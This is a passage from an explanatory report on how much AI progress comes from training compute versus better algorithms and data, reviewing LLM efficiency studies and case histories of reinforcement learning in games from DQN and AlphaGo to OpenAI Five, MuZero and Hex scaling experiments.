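Later studies have generally found faster progress, but their estimates are very uncertain. The review in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives central estimates of 3 to 20 times a year for pretraining, with intervals that range from 1.1 to 300. Its author, who also worked on the study by Ho and colleagues, guesses that the rate is 10 times a year if post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

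One reason for the uncertainty is that the regression by Ho and colleagues assumes all developers have equally good methods at a given date. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the benefit of their methods will look like a benefit of compute. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this sort of bias could mean efficiency grew as much as nine times more slowly than Ho and colleagues estimated, but that it could also have made their estimate too low.

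### What 809 recent models show

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to deal with this problem by estimating a separate effect for each major developer. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Their equation was

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model,

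where y is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The model term is whatever remains.

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) with the same compute and the same kind of developer. Shared progress was therefore worth

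10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5 times the compute.

The fitted gain occurred entirely between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. This is hard to reconcile with steady exponential progress, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule it out.

Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among its sources. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, developer and period together explained about 21%, and 47% was specific to individual models. The model-specific share is large partly because most of the entries are versions of 211 base models. Versions of the same base model have the same compute figure, so the equation can't explain differences in their scores. Among models from the ten major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

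The headline result concerns the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, with the share rising from 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These are shares of each model's level of performance, and such shares depend on the baseline used. The change from one model to another is easier to interpret:

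| Contribution to change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, enough to account for the whole rise from 30.2% to 84.6%. Shared progress contributed a 7.5-fold gain, so compute's share was 81% on a log scale.

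Small models depended much more on better methods. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Some of that efficiency probably came from the compute of larger models, whose output developers used as training data. Epoch AI points out that counting only the small model's compute leaves this out. Microsoft, whose Phi models rely heavily on such data, had an estimated 60-fold efficiency advantage over small developers.

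### How much the frontier result depends on the compute figures

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6ND, or six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They included fine-tuning tokens only when developers disclosed them, and the formula doesn't count the compute used for reinforcement learning. They also left out ten reasoning models. When they added these models back, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor.

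The estimates for undisclosed models matter more. The data put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be eight times the largest known run. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^26, about one-nineteenth as much. With that figure and the same coefficient, compute would have grown about 260-fold and contributed +1.9 instead of +2.9, which is still three-quarters of the total rise. The lower estimate would also remove most of the −1.3 in the table, a value that implies GPT-4.5 was surprisingly inefficient.

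Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose size came from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that estimates undisclosed figures. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute still seemed to explain most of the rise from Llama 2. But they put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, at 10^25.8 FLOP, the figure 6ND gives when all of its parameters are counted. Counting only the parameters used for each token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times as much as Llama 2.

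With the corrected figure, compute would contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds, or roughly a quarter. This estimate is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data and refitting the equation would also change the coefficient. Still, the check supports the main result less well than it seems to.

The size of the shared gain also depends on which models are in the sample. The published coefficients imply a gain of 2.2 times for the major developers' models, but about 51 times for the larger half of those models, because extra compute raised scores less in that half and the period effect was larger. Compute probably contributed most of the improvement between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, but the estimate of 80–90% is much too precise.

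### Why the two causes can't simply be added

All of these regressions treat a better method as a fixed multiple of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by replacing the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones. If their separate effects multiplied, four improvements made since 2017 should have reduced the required compute 3.55-fold, but together they reduced it only 1.33-fold.

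They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that developers mostly used for text before 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. Above an estimated floor of 1.9, the loss followed

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage widens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the compute typical of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77-fold. A Transformer with the older components had nearly the same scaling exponent as the modern one, 0.089, so the gains from the newer components didn't depend much on scale.

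The fitted curves show what this does to an attempt to divide the credit. The table gives the compute an LSTM would need to match each model:

| Model | Trained with 10^16 FLOP | Trained with 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10^16 | 10^19 |
| Transformer | 1.5 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^21 |

If a developer goes from an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10^19, effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, rises about 220,000-fold. Changing the method before adding compute multiplies effective compute by 15, which is 22% of the total increase on a log scale. Changing it afterward multiplies effective compute by 220, or 44%. The 22-point difference exists only because the developer did both, so it belongs to neither cause alone. Shapley values would split it equally and give the method 33%, but the equal split is a convention and doesn't identify a cause.

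The size of the interaction between compute and method also depends on the unit. The change of method lowers loss by 0.56 points at the smaller budget and 0.64 at the larger, so the order of the two changes hardly matters when progress is measured in loss. The interaction looks large when progress is measured in effective compute.

### Progress without new inventions

Scale-dependent methods, whose advantage grows with compute, can make a regression show algorithmic progress in years when nobody invents anything. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 levels of compute than at 2018 levels. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only added compute, a comparison with LSTMs would show a tenfold efficiency gain over those seven years, even though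 the algorithm had stayed the same.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the historical gain came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. They extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla split of parameters and data gave another 3.7-fold. Everything else they could account for, including mixture-of-experts models, gave 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a log scale.

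The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The finding that the gap widens with scale is much better supported, because it appeared within the tested range. Even within that range, better settings for LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort on tuning Transformers.

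This is hard to check with historical data. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Mertens and colleagues found that the benefit of compute was slightly greater in later periods, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. Using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, it puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold for developers who kept scaling up, but 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers. Forethought also argues that mixture-of-experts models are scale-dependent, because other experiments found that they gave 7- and 20-fold gains, well above the twofold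 gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the extreme case as a formula. In the standard model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

so once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring nothing until compute catches up. The same appendix offers another reading of the evidence. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected compute to grow. If compute had grown slowly, they might have put the same effort into methods for small models and made more progress there than the past record suggests.

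### Better data and double counting

A date effect also includes gains from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these gains were the larger part, and that the progress of 2022 to 2024 came mainly from bigger models and more data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models with different combinations of training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then comparing the models on ten fairly easy tests.

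At 10^19 FLOP, switching to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. Switching to both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute (1.57-fold a year for six years), less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Efficiency gains therefore don't simply multiply, even at a fixed scale.

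The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than architecture for small models, but it may be much weaker evidence about large ones. Patel and Han think careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was to make much larger runs possible. When a better recipe lets a training run succeed that would otherwise fail, the improvement isn't measured as an efficiency gain.

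Byrnes objects that the standard figures mix up several things. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to about a tenfold gain, or roughly 30% a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated algorithmic progress at about 4 times a year. Byrnes takes this to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he finds implausible for a technology that changed so little.

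He suspects that part of Amodei's figure is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to wait for one another. If its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, they might reasonably call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But an estimate of training compute based on the number of chips and normal utilisation already includes that gain.

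As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He suggests a split of 6-fold for cheaper hardware, 5-fold for better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold for engineering and 8-fold for better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the example shows only that his account is possible. Byrnes also says he has never trained a language model. His point about double counting is still sound, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of Amodei's figure it explains.

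### Compute and the length of tasks

AI systems eventually score close to the maximum on exams, so some researchers instead measure the length of the tasks these systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and uses those times as the task lengths. It then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months.

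Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked it to compute in two steps. First, task length grows as a power of effective compute. Second, better methods come from experiments, so algorithmic progress grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. In growth rates,

task length = γ × (training compute + r × experimental compute),

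where γ is the return on effective compute and r the return on experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of task length.

A comparison of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave an estimate of about 0.45 for γ. These families were used because the models in each had nearly the same training method. With this γ, ten times the compute lets models complete tasks 2.8 times as long. If task length doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold a year, and compute alone would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods had to contribute the equivalent of another 3.5-fold increase in compute. The 95% interval on that factor runs from 2 to 37.

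Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029 if compute kept to its old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress toward it falls within the slowdown.

The forecast follows from the assumptions more than from the data. The model makes experimental compute the only source of better methods, so it can't show whether researchers could make up for scarce compute with better ideas. Adding human researchers as a second source hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of task length by 45%. But that calculation still doesn't allow AI systems to do the research, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes the case in which AI research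 speeds itself up without more compute.

Task length has since stopped following the proportional relationship. In its 2026 update, METR found that task length doubled about every four months across models released in 2024 and 2025, or eightfold a year. Growth in training compute didn't speed up to match, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the latest year with little growth in training compute. With γ at 0.45, eightfold growth in task length would require effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold, better methods would have had to supply a factor of about 25, far more than before.

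METR's tasks are mostly programming, which AI companies have prioritized, so the acceleration in task length may overstate progress in general. But Epoch AI's broader index of benchmarks sped up at about the same time, and reinforcement learning (RL) is the most likely cause of both. RL initially used a small share of training compute, so developers could increase RL compute very quickly while total compute grew at its usual pace. Such rapid increases become more expensive as RL takes up more of the total, and task length may then return to a slower trend.

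## Case histories of reinforcement learning in games, 2013 to 2021

Developers scaled up reinforcement learning on games before they used it to train reasoning models. In Epoch AI's table, training compute grows by a factor of about 40 million in six years, from 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP for DQN, DeepMind's 2013 Atari program, to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft program.

| System | Year | Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
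|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2013 | Atari | 2.8 × 10^15 | Beat a human expert at 3 of 7 games |
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | Go | 3.8 × 10^20 | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10^21 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | 6.5 × 10^20 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Go, chess, shogi | 1.1 × 10^20 | Superhuman at all three |
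| KataGo | 2019 | Go | 2.3 × 10^19 | Won 60% of 400 games against ELF OpenGo |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10^22 | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| OpenAI Five Rerun | 2019 | Dota 2 | 1.3 × 10^22 | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10^23 | Grandmaster level |
| MuZero | 2019 | Atari, Go, chess, shogi | 4.8 × 10^19 | 731% of human score on the median Atari game |

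These figures aren't all directly comparable, because several leave out the compute used to play the training games, which can be most of the total.

### DQN and the Atari score

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network received the last four screen images and estimated how many points would follow from each possible action. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one to find new tactics. It kept the last million frames in memory and learned from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay, which allowed it to use each frame in many updates.

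Researchers usually report Atari results as a human-normalised score:

100% × (program − random play) / (human − random play).

Random play scores 0% and the human tester 100%. Applied to the published averages, the formula gives:

| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
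| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The mean score is 143% of the human score, but the median is only 53%. Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the mean. A program can, however, fail completely at the hardest games without lowering the median. The human standard also varies between papers. Mnih and colleagues' player practised each game for about two hours and scored much higher than the people in an earlier benchmark paper.

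DQN needed about 1/170 of the compute used for AlexNet a year earlier. One of AlexNet's GPUs, running at a third of its peak speed, could perform that many operations in about an hour and a half. Two decades before DQN, the program TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by self-play and outplayed the best humans, but its method had worked less well for chess, Go and checkers. By 2013, researchers clearly had enough compute for a result like DQN's, but they had lacked a stable way to train a deep network on rewards.

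### AlphaGo and the Elo scale

Go took far more compute. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network then played earlier versions of itself, and updates made the winning side's moves more likely. After this reinforcement learning, it won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people. Another network, the value network, learned to predict a game's winner by training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. During a match, the program, AlphaGo, combined the networks with a search through possible continuations.

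Imitation seems to have taken much more compute than reinforcement learning. According to the paper, as quoted in *Paper discussion*, a thread on a Go forum, the self-play stage for choosing moves took one day on 50 GPUs. A participant estimated that the imitation stage took 150 GPU-weeks, about 20 times as much.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A win rate that close to 100% shows which side is stronger but not by how much, so researchers use Elo ratings, which they calculate from games among many players. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

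1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A gap of 230 points corresponds to a win rate of 79%.

Elo ratings are comparable only within the group of players used to calculate them. In the paper on KataGo, a later Go program, KataGo's rating in one tournament is 1,329 after about two days of training. In another tournament, it is −850 after 1.75 days, because the zero point is different. Ratings are even harder to compare across games, which differ in how much luck they involve and how many Elo points separate a beginner from a champion. Atari scores don't involve an opponent. There is therefore no common scale for plotting the performance of all these systems against their compute.

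AlphaGo also benefited from more compute during play. A version running on 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against one running on 8, a gap of about 210 Elo points. Training could replace some of the computation done during play. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games from the same position with the self-play network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

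### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how it started from random play and used the loop of search and self-play that AlphaZero later used. DeepMind trained it twice. The compute figures below assume 200 moves per game and one network evaluation per simulated continuation.

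| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 days | 40 days |
| Layers in the network (approximate) | 40 | 80 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Compute for self-play (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Match result | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The long run used about 12 times the compute of the short run and produced a program with an Elo rating of 5,185. On the same scale, AlphaGo Fan had 3,144 points, AlphaGo Lee 3,739 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. The effect of the extra compute is harder to estimate because the short run's program beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and a perfect score sets only a lower limit on the rating gap. A player with a 97% win rate would have less than a 5% chance of winning 100 games in a row, so the short run's program was probably at least 600 points above AlphaGo Lee. The extra compute therefore probably added at most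 about 850 points, if differences in thinking time between the matches didn't matter.

Better network design also contributed a lot. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, improved AlphaGo by over 600 Elo points. Using one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions added about another 600. But the training games came from AlphaGo Zero after three days of self-play, so the test measures the value of the design when good data, produced with a great deal of compute, is already available.

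David Silver of DeepMind drew a stronger conclusion from AlphaGo Zero, telling a news agency that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computation. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, which quotes him, contrasts AlphaGo Zero's 4 processors and 4.9 million training games with its predecessor's 48 processors and 30 million games. But the 4 processors only ran the finished program. Training it took thousands of times more computation than the comparison suggests, because each self-play move involved 1,600 simulated continuations. Even AlphaGo Zero's short training run used about 14 times as much compute as Epoch AI lists for AlphaGo Lee.

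The table at the start of this section shows AlphaGo Zero using a third of AlphaGo Lee's compute, but the AlphaGo Zero figure very probably leaves out self-play. The AlphaZero figure appears to leave it out too. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years. If Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP were the total for that run, each chip would have performed about 8.5 × 10^10 operations a second, around 5% of the peak speed of one of the GPUs used to train AlexNet. The Chessprogramming wiki gives 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions each. For a 20-block network on a Go board, those updates alone would take about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's figure.

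Training also reduced the need for search. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first-choice move without search, nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan's rating with 176 GPUs. Search added another 2,130 points, so the program's strength came from compute used during play as well as during training.

### KataGo

DeepMind used thousands of chips to train AlphaZero. David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, showed that so many were not necessary by training a comparable program, KataGo, with far fewer.

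Wu compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo had trained for two weeks on about 2,000 V100 GPUs, or 74 GPU-years, while KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both programs searched the same number of continuations, and 246 and 254 of 400 in two matches with equal time per move. A rough count of self-play computation, adjusted for network size, also found that KataGo used about one-fiftieth as much.

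Wu then retrained KataGo in runs of about two days, removing one technique from each, and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, to finish more games | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25× |
| Giving each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60× |
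| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |

These factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the product is too low because some techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Differences in software and hardware setup may account for some of the rest. The last two rows account for a factor of about 2.6 and rely on features of Go, so not all of the saving would carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a 2026 study, argues that long Go games make it worthwhile to finish more games, while chess may benefit more from additional searched positions.

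Within KataGo's own training run, more compute still went with better play. Wu rates it a strong amateur after 18 hours, a strong professional after 42 hours and superhuman after 7.5 days. From 18 hours to the end of the run, it gained about 290 Elo points with each doubling of training time. These figures don't show exactly what a shorter run could have achieved, because Wu cut the learning rate tenfold on day 17 to maximize the final network's strength. A run planned to last one week would have made that cut sooner and probably ended up stronger than KataGo was after a week.

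By the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's newest networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the original, and were stronger. Better methods had greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of play, and adding more compute still improved play. But the same paper reported that programs trained specifically to attack KataGo could beat it, so a high rating against ordinary opponents didn't mean it had no serious weaknesses.

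Epoch AI's figures can't be used to measure how much less compute KataGo used than AlphaZero. They imply that KataGo used only about 5 times less. But by Wu's count, KataGo's self-play in the first two days was equivalent to 2.5 billion evaluations of a 20-block network, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is more than the 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for the whole run.

### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

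Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. A program makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a network of 159 million parameters to play Dota 2. The program played against its own latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. It was rewarded for winning and for useful steps along the way, such as gathering resources. OpenAI limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters and used hand-written rules for some decisions, such as what to buy.

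In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but its win rate excluding those was still 99.0%.

Berner and colleagues call scaling up existing methods the key ingredient, and the training record gives that claim some support. OpenAI tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a lead of 8.3 points means a win rate of about 80%. The rating kept rising as the program went from random play to beating amateurs, professionals and then the champions. With this method and these settings, stopping much earlier would have produced a weaker player. However, the curve exaggerates the late gains because OpenAI tested old versions of the program on the final version of the game, which those versions had never seen in training.

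OpenAI then tested how much of the compute had been necessary. During the original run, it had made more than twenty changes to the network, the game and the program's inputs without restarting training. A second run, called Rerun, started from scratch with the final network, settings and game version.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute for updates (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
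| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun needed only 19% of the compute OpenAI Five had used before the championship, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. The comparison is cleaner than most because the developer, the game and the basic method were the same. But it doesn't show that OpenAI could have used so little compute from the start, because Rerun depended on what the team had learned during the first ten months. Berner and colleagues say that training it without those lessons would have been impossible. Rerun is a good example of experiments reducing the compute a later run needs, but its total doesn't include the compute used in those experiments.

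Even Rerun probably used more compute than it needed to reach its level of skill. In small tests of early training, batches eight times as large reached the same skill in 2.5 times fewer updates, which took 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much compute. OpenAI accepted the extra compute because smaller batches would have lengthened Rerun from two months to an estimated five. Berner and colleagues suspect, however, that large batches become more efficient later in training.

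The figures for both runs, like Epoch AI's, count only the compute used for updates. The GPUs that performed the updates accounted for about 30% of the cost. Another 30% went on GPUs that chose moves during self-play, 30% on ordinary processors that ran the game, and 10% on everything else. The total for OpenAI Five also leaves out compute used before the project's last restart.

### AlphaStar and the end of the climb

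DeepMind developed AlphaStar at about the same time for StarCraft II, another fast strategy game with hidden information. Like OpenAI Five, it used a recurrent network and learned from rewards. According to Berner and colleagues, it differed mainly in its opponents and its use of human games. DeepMind trained a league of agents, some of which learned to beat particular others, and used statistics from human replays to guide choices such as what to build. During training, the part of the system that evaluated positions could also see information hidden from the player.

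AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's online ladder. Its compute figure is the highest of the game systems in the table, 1.6 times that of OpenAI Five, but the OpenAI figure counts only the compute used for updates, so it isn't clear which system used more. DeepMind's approach also did not isolate the effect of compute, because the training league and the human data changed along with the scale.

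Training compute for game systems then stopped reaching new highs. Epoch AI lists 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for GOAT, DeepMind's 2021 agent for a large collection of 3D games, and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP for Student of Games, which DeepMind built in the same year to play both chess and poker. Both figures are well below AlphaStar's. DeepMind designed the two systems to play a wider range of games, so their lower totals don't show that the same performance now required less compute.

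### MuZero and how much experience Atari needs

MuZero, another DeepMind system from 2019, combined AlphaZero's search with a learned model of the game. AlphaZero needed the rules to work out where a move would lead, whereas MuZero learned to predict what mattered for its decisions, so it could also plan in Atari games without being given their rules.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compares MuZero's progress with that of other Atari systems. The table shows how the amount of play per game grew after DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN.

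| System | Date | Frames per game | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours |

The most ambitious projects eventually used 90 billion frames per game, 450 times as many as DQN. At 60 frames a second, DQN's total equals 39 days of play, and 90 billion frames equals 48 years. (The paper gives DQN's figure as 38.6 hours, which must be a mistake for 38.6 days.) Training still became faster because developers ran many copies of the game at once and MuZero used tens of TPUs.

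Dorner found that the best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they used 200 million. Roughly half of the progress was therefore associated with more experience, and the rest came from better methods and more compute per frame. Dorner also cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that better hardware accounted for about half of the progress in computer chess and Go. The two estimates are similar, but the Atari trend rests on few record results, and the split doesn't mean that more frames alone would have delivered half the gain. DQN's learning curve gives little reason to think that billions of frames would have helped it much.

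The hardest games needed different methods. DQN did poorly at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can go for a long time without any reward. No system exceeded the human score on all 57 games of the standard set until Agent57 did in 2020. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Agent57's additional controller, which adapted how the system learned in each game.

### Less experience can mean more compute

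Dorner mainly asked how much less experience newer methods needed. For each task, Dorner chose a fixed score and used published learning curves to find how many frames or simulation steps each program took to reach it. Sample efficiency is one divided by that number.

| Task | Sample efficiency doubled every |
|---|---|
| Atari, median over 57 games | 10–18 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies, given exact positions | 5–24 months |
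| Controlling simulated bodies, given only images | 4–9 months |

Progress was uneven. Atari methods hardly improved in 2016, then improved quickly after researchers began having programs predict a range of possible rewards for each action instead of just the average. The fastest rates, on the image-based tasks, are the least reliable because those tasks dated only from 2018. If the trend on one of them had continued, a program would have learned to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. Dorner also couldn't retune the older programs, whose developers had often aimed for the highest final score rather than fast learning.

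Needing less experience isn't the same as needing less compute. Ignoring the cost of running the game,

training compute = amount of experience × compute per unit of experience.

A program can learn more from each frame by replaying it in more updates, training a second network to check the first, or planning with a learned model, all of which take extra computation. Researchers made a DQN variant called Rainbow more than 10 times as sample-efficient on a set of Atari games, mainly by updating its network more often. One version used 32 times as much compute per frame. If it needed a tenth of the frames, its total compute would still have risen about threefold. Dorner notes that most improvements took much less compute than this, and that the DQN variants behind most of the Atari gains had networks of the same size.

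OpenAI Five learned best from games that its current version had just played. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of early training, and using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently at all. OpenAI therefore used each sample about once and simulated more games.

The better choice depends on how hard it is to collect experience. A robot wears out and can't run a thousand times faster than real time, so its developers may accept using more compute to save a few hours of practice. In a simulation that takes little compute to run, the same method could increase the total compute needed for training. Dorner's doubling times, which measure savings in experience, therefore can't be compared directly with the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, which measures savings in compute.

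## Scaling experiments with game-playing and control agents

DeepMind and OpenAI changed their methods while they added compute, so the histories of AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five don't isolate the effect of compute. Smaller experiments come closer to doing so. Researchers have trained hundreds of agents (programs that choose actions) on board games, simple video games and simulated robots, using one RL method and varying only the size of the network and the amount of training.

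### Compute and playing strength in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the game Hex to vary difficulty as well as compute. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A smaller board makes the game easier without changing the rules. Jones used a version of AlphaZero to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the longest runs used about 10^17 FLOP.

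Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and played them against one another to calculate Elo ratings, with perfect play set at zero. On each board, the best rating at each level of compute follows the same pattern. With very little compute, the agents play at random. Beyond some point, the rating rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and it levels off at perfect play. On the rising part,

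Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × board size − 4,400,

where C is training compute in FLOP.

Ten times the compute adds about 510 points on every board. Each step up in board size takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute for perfect play. On the 9 × 9 board, perfect play takes

10^((430 × 9 + 4,400) / 510) ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

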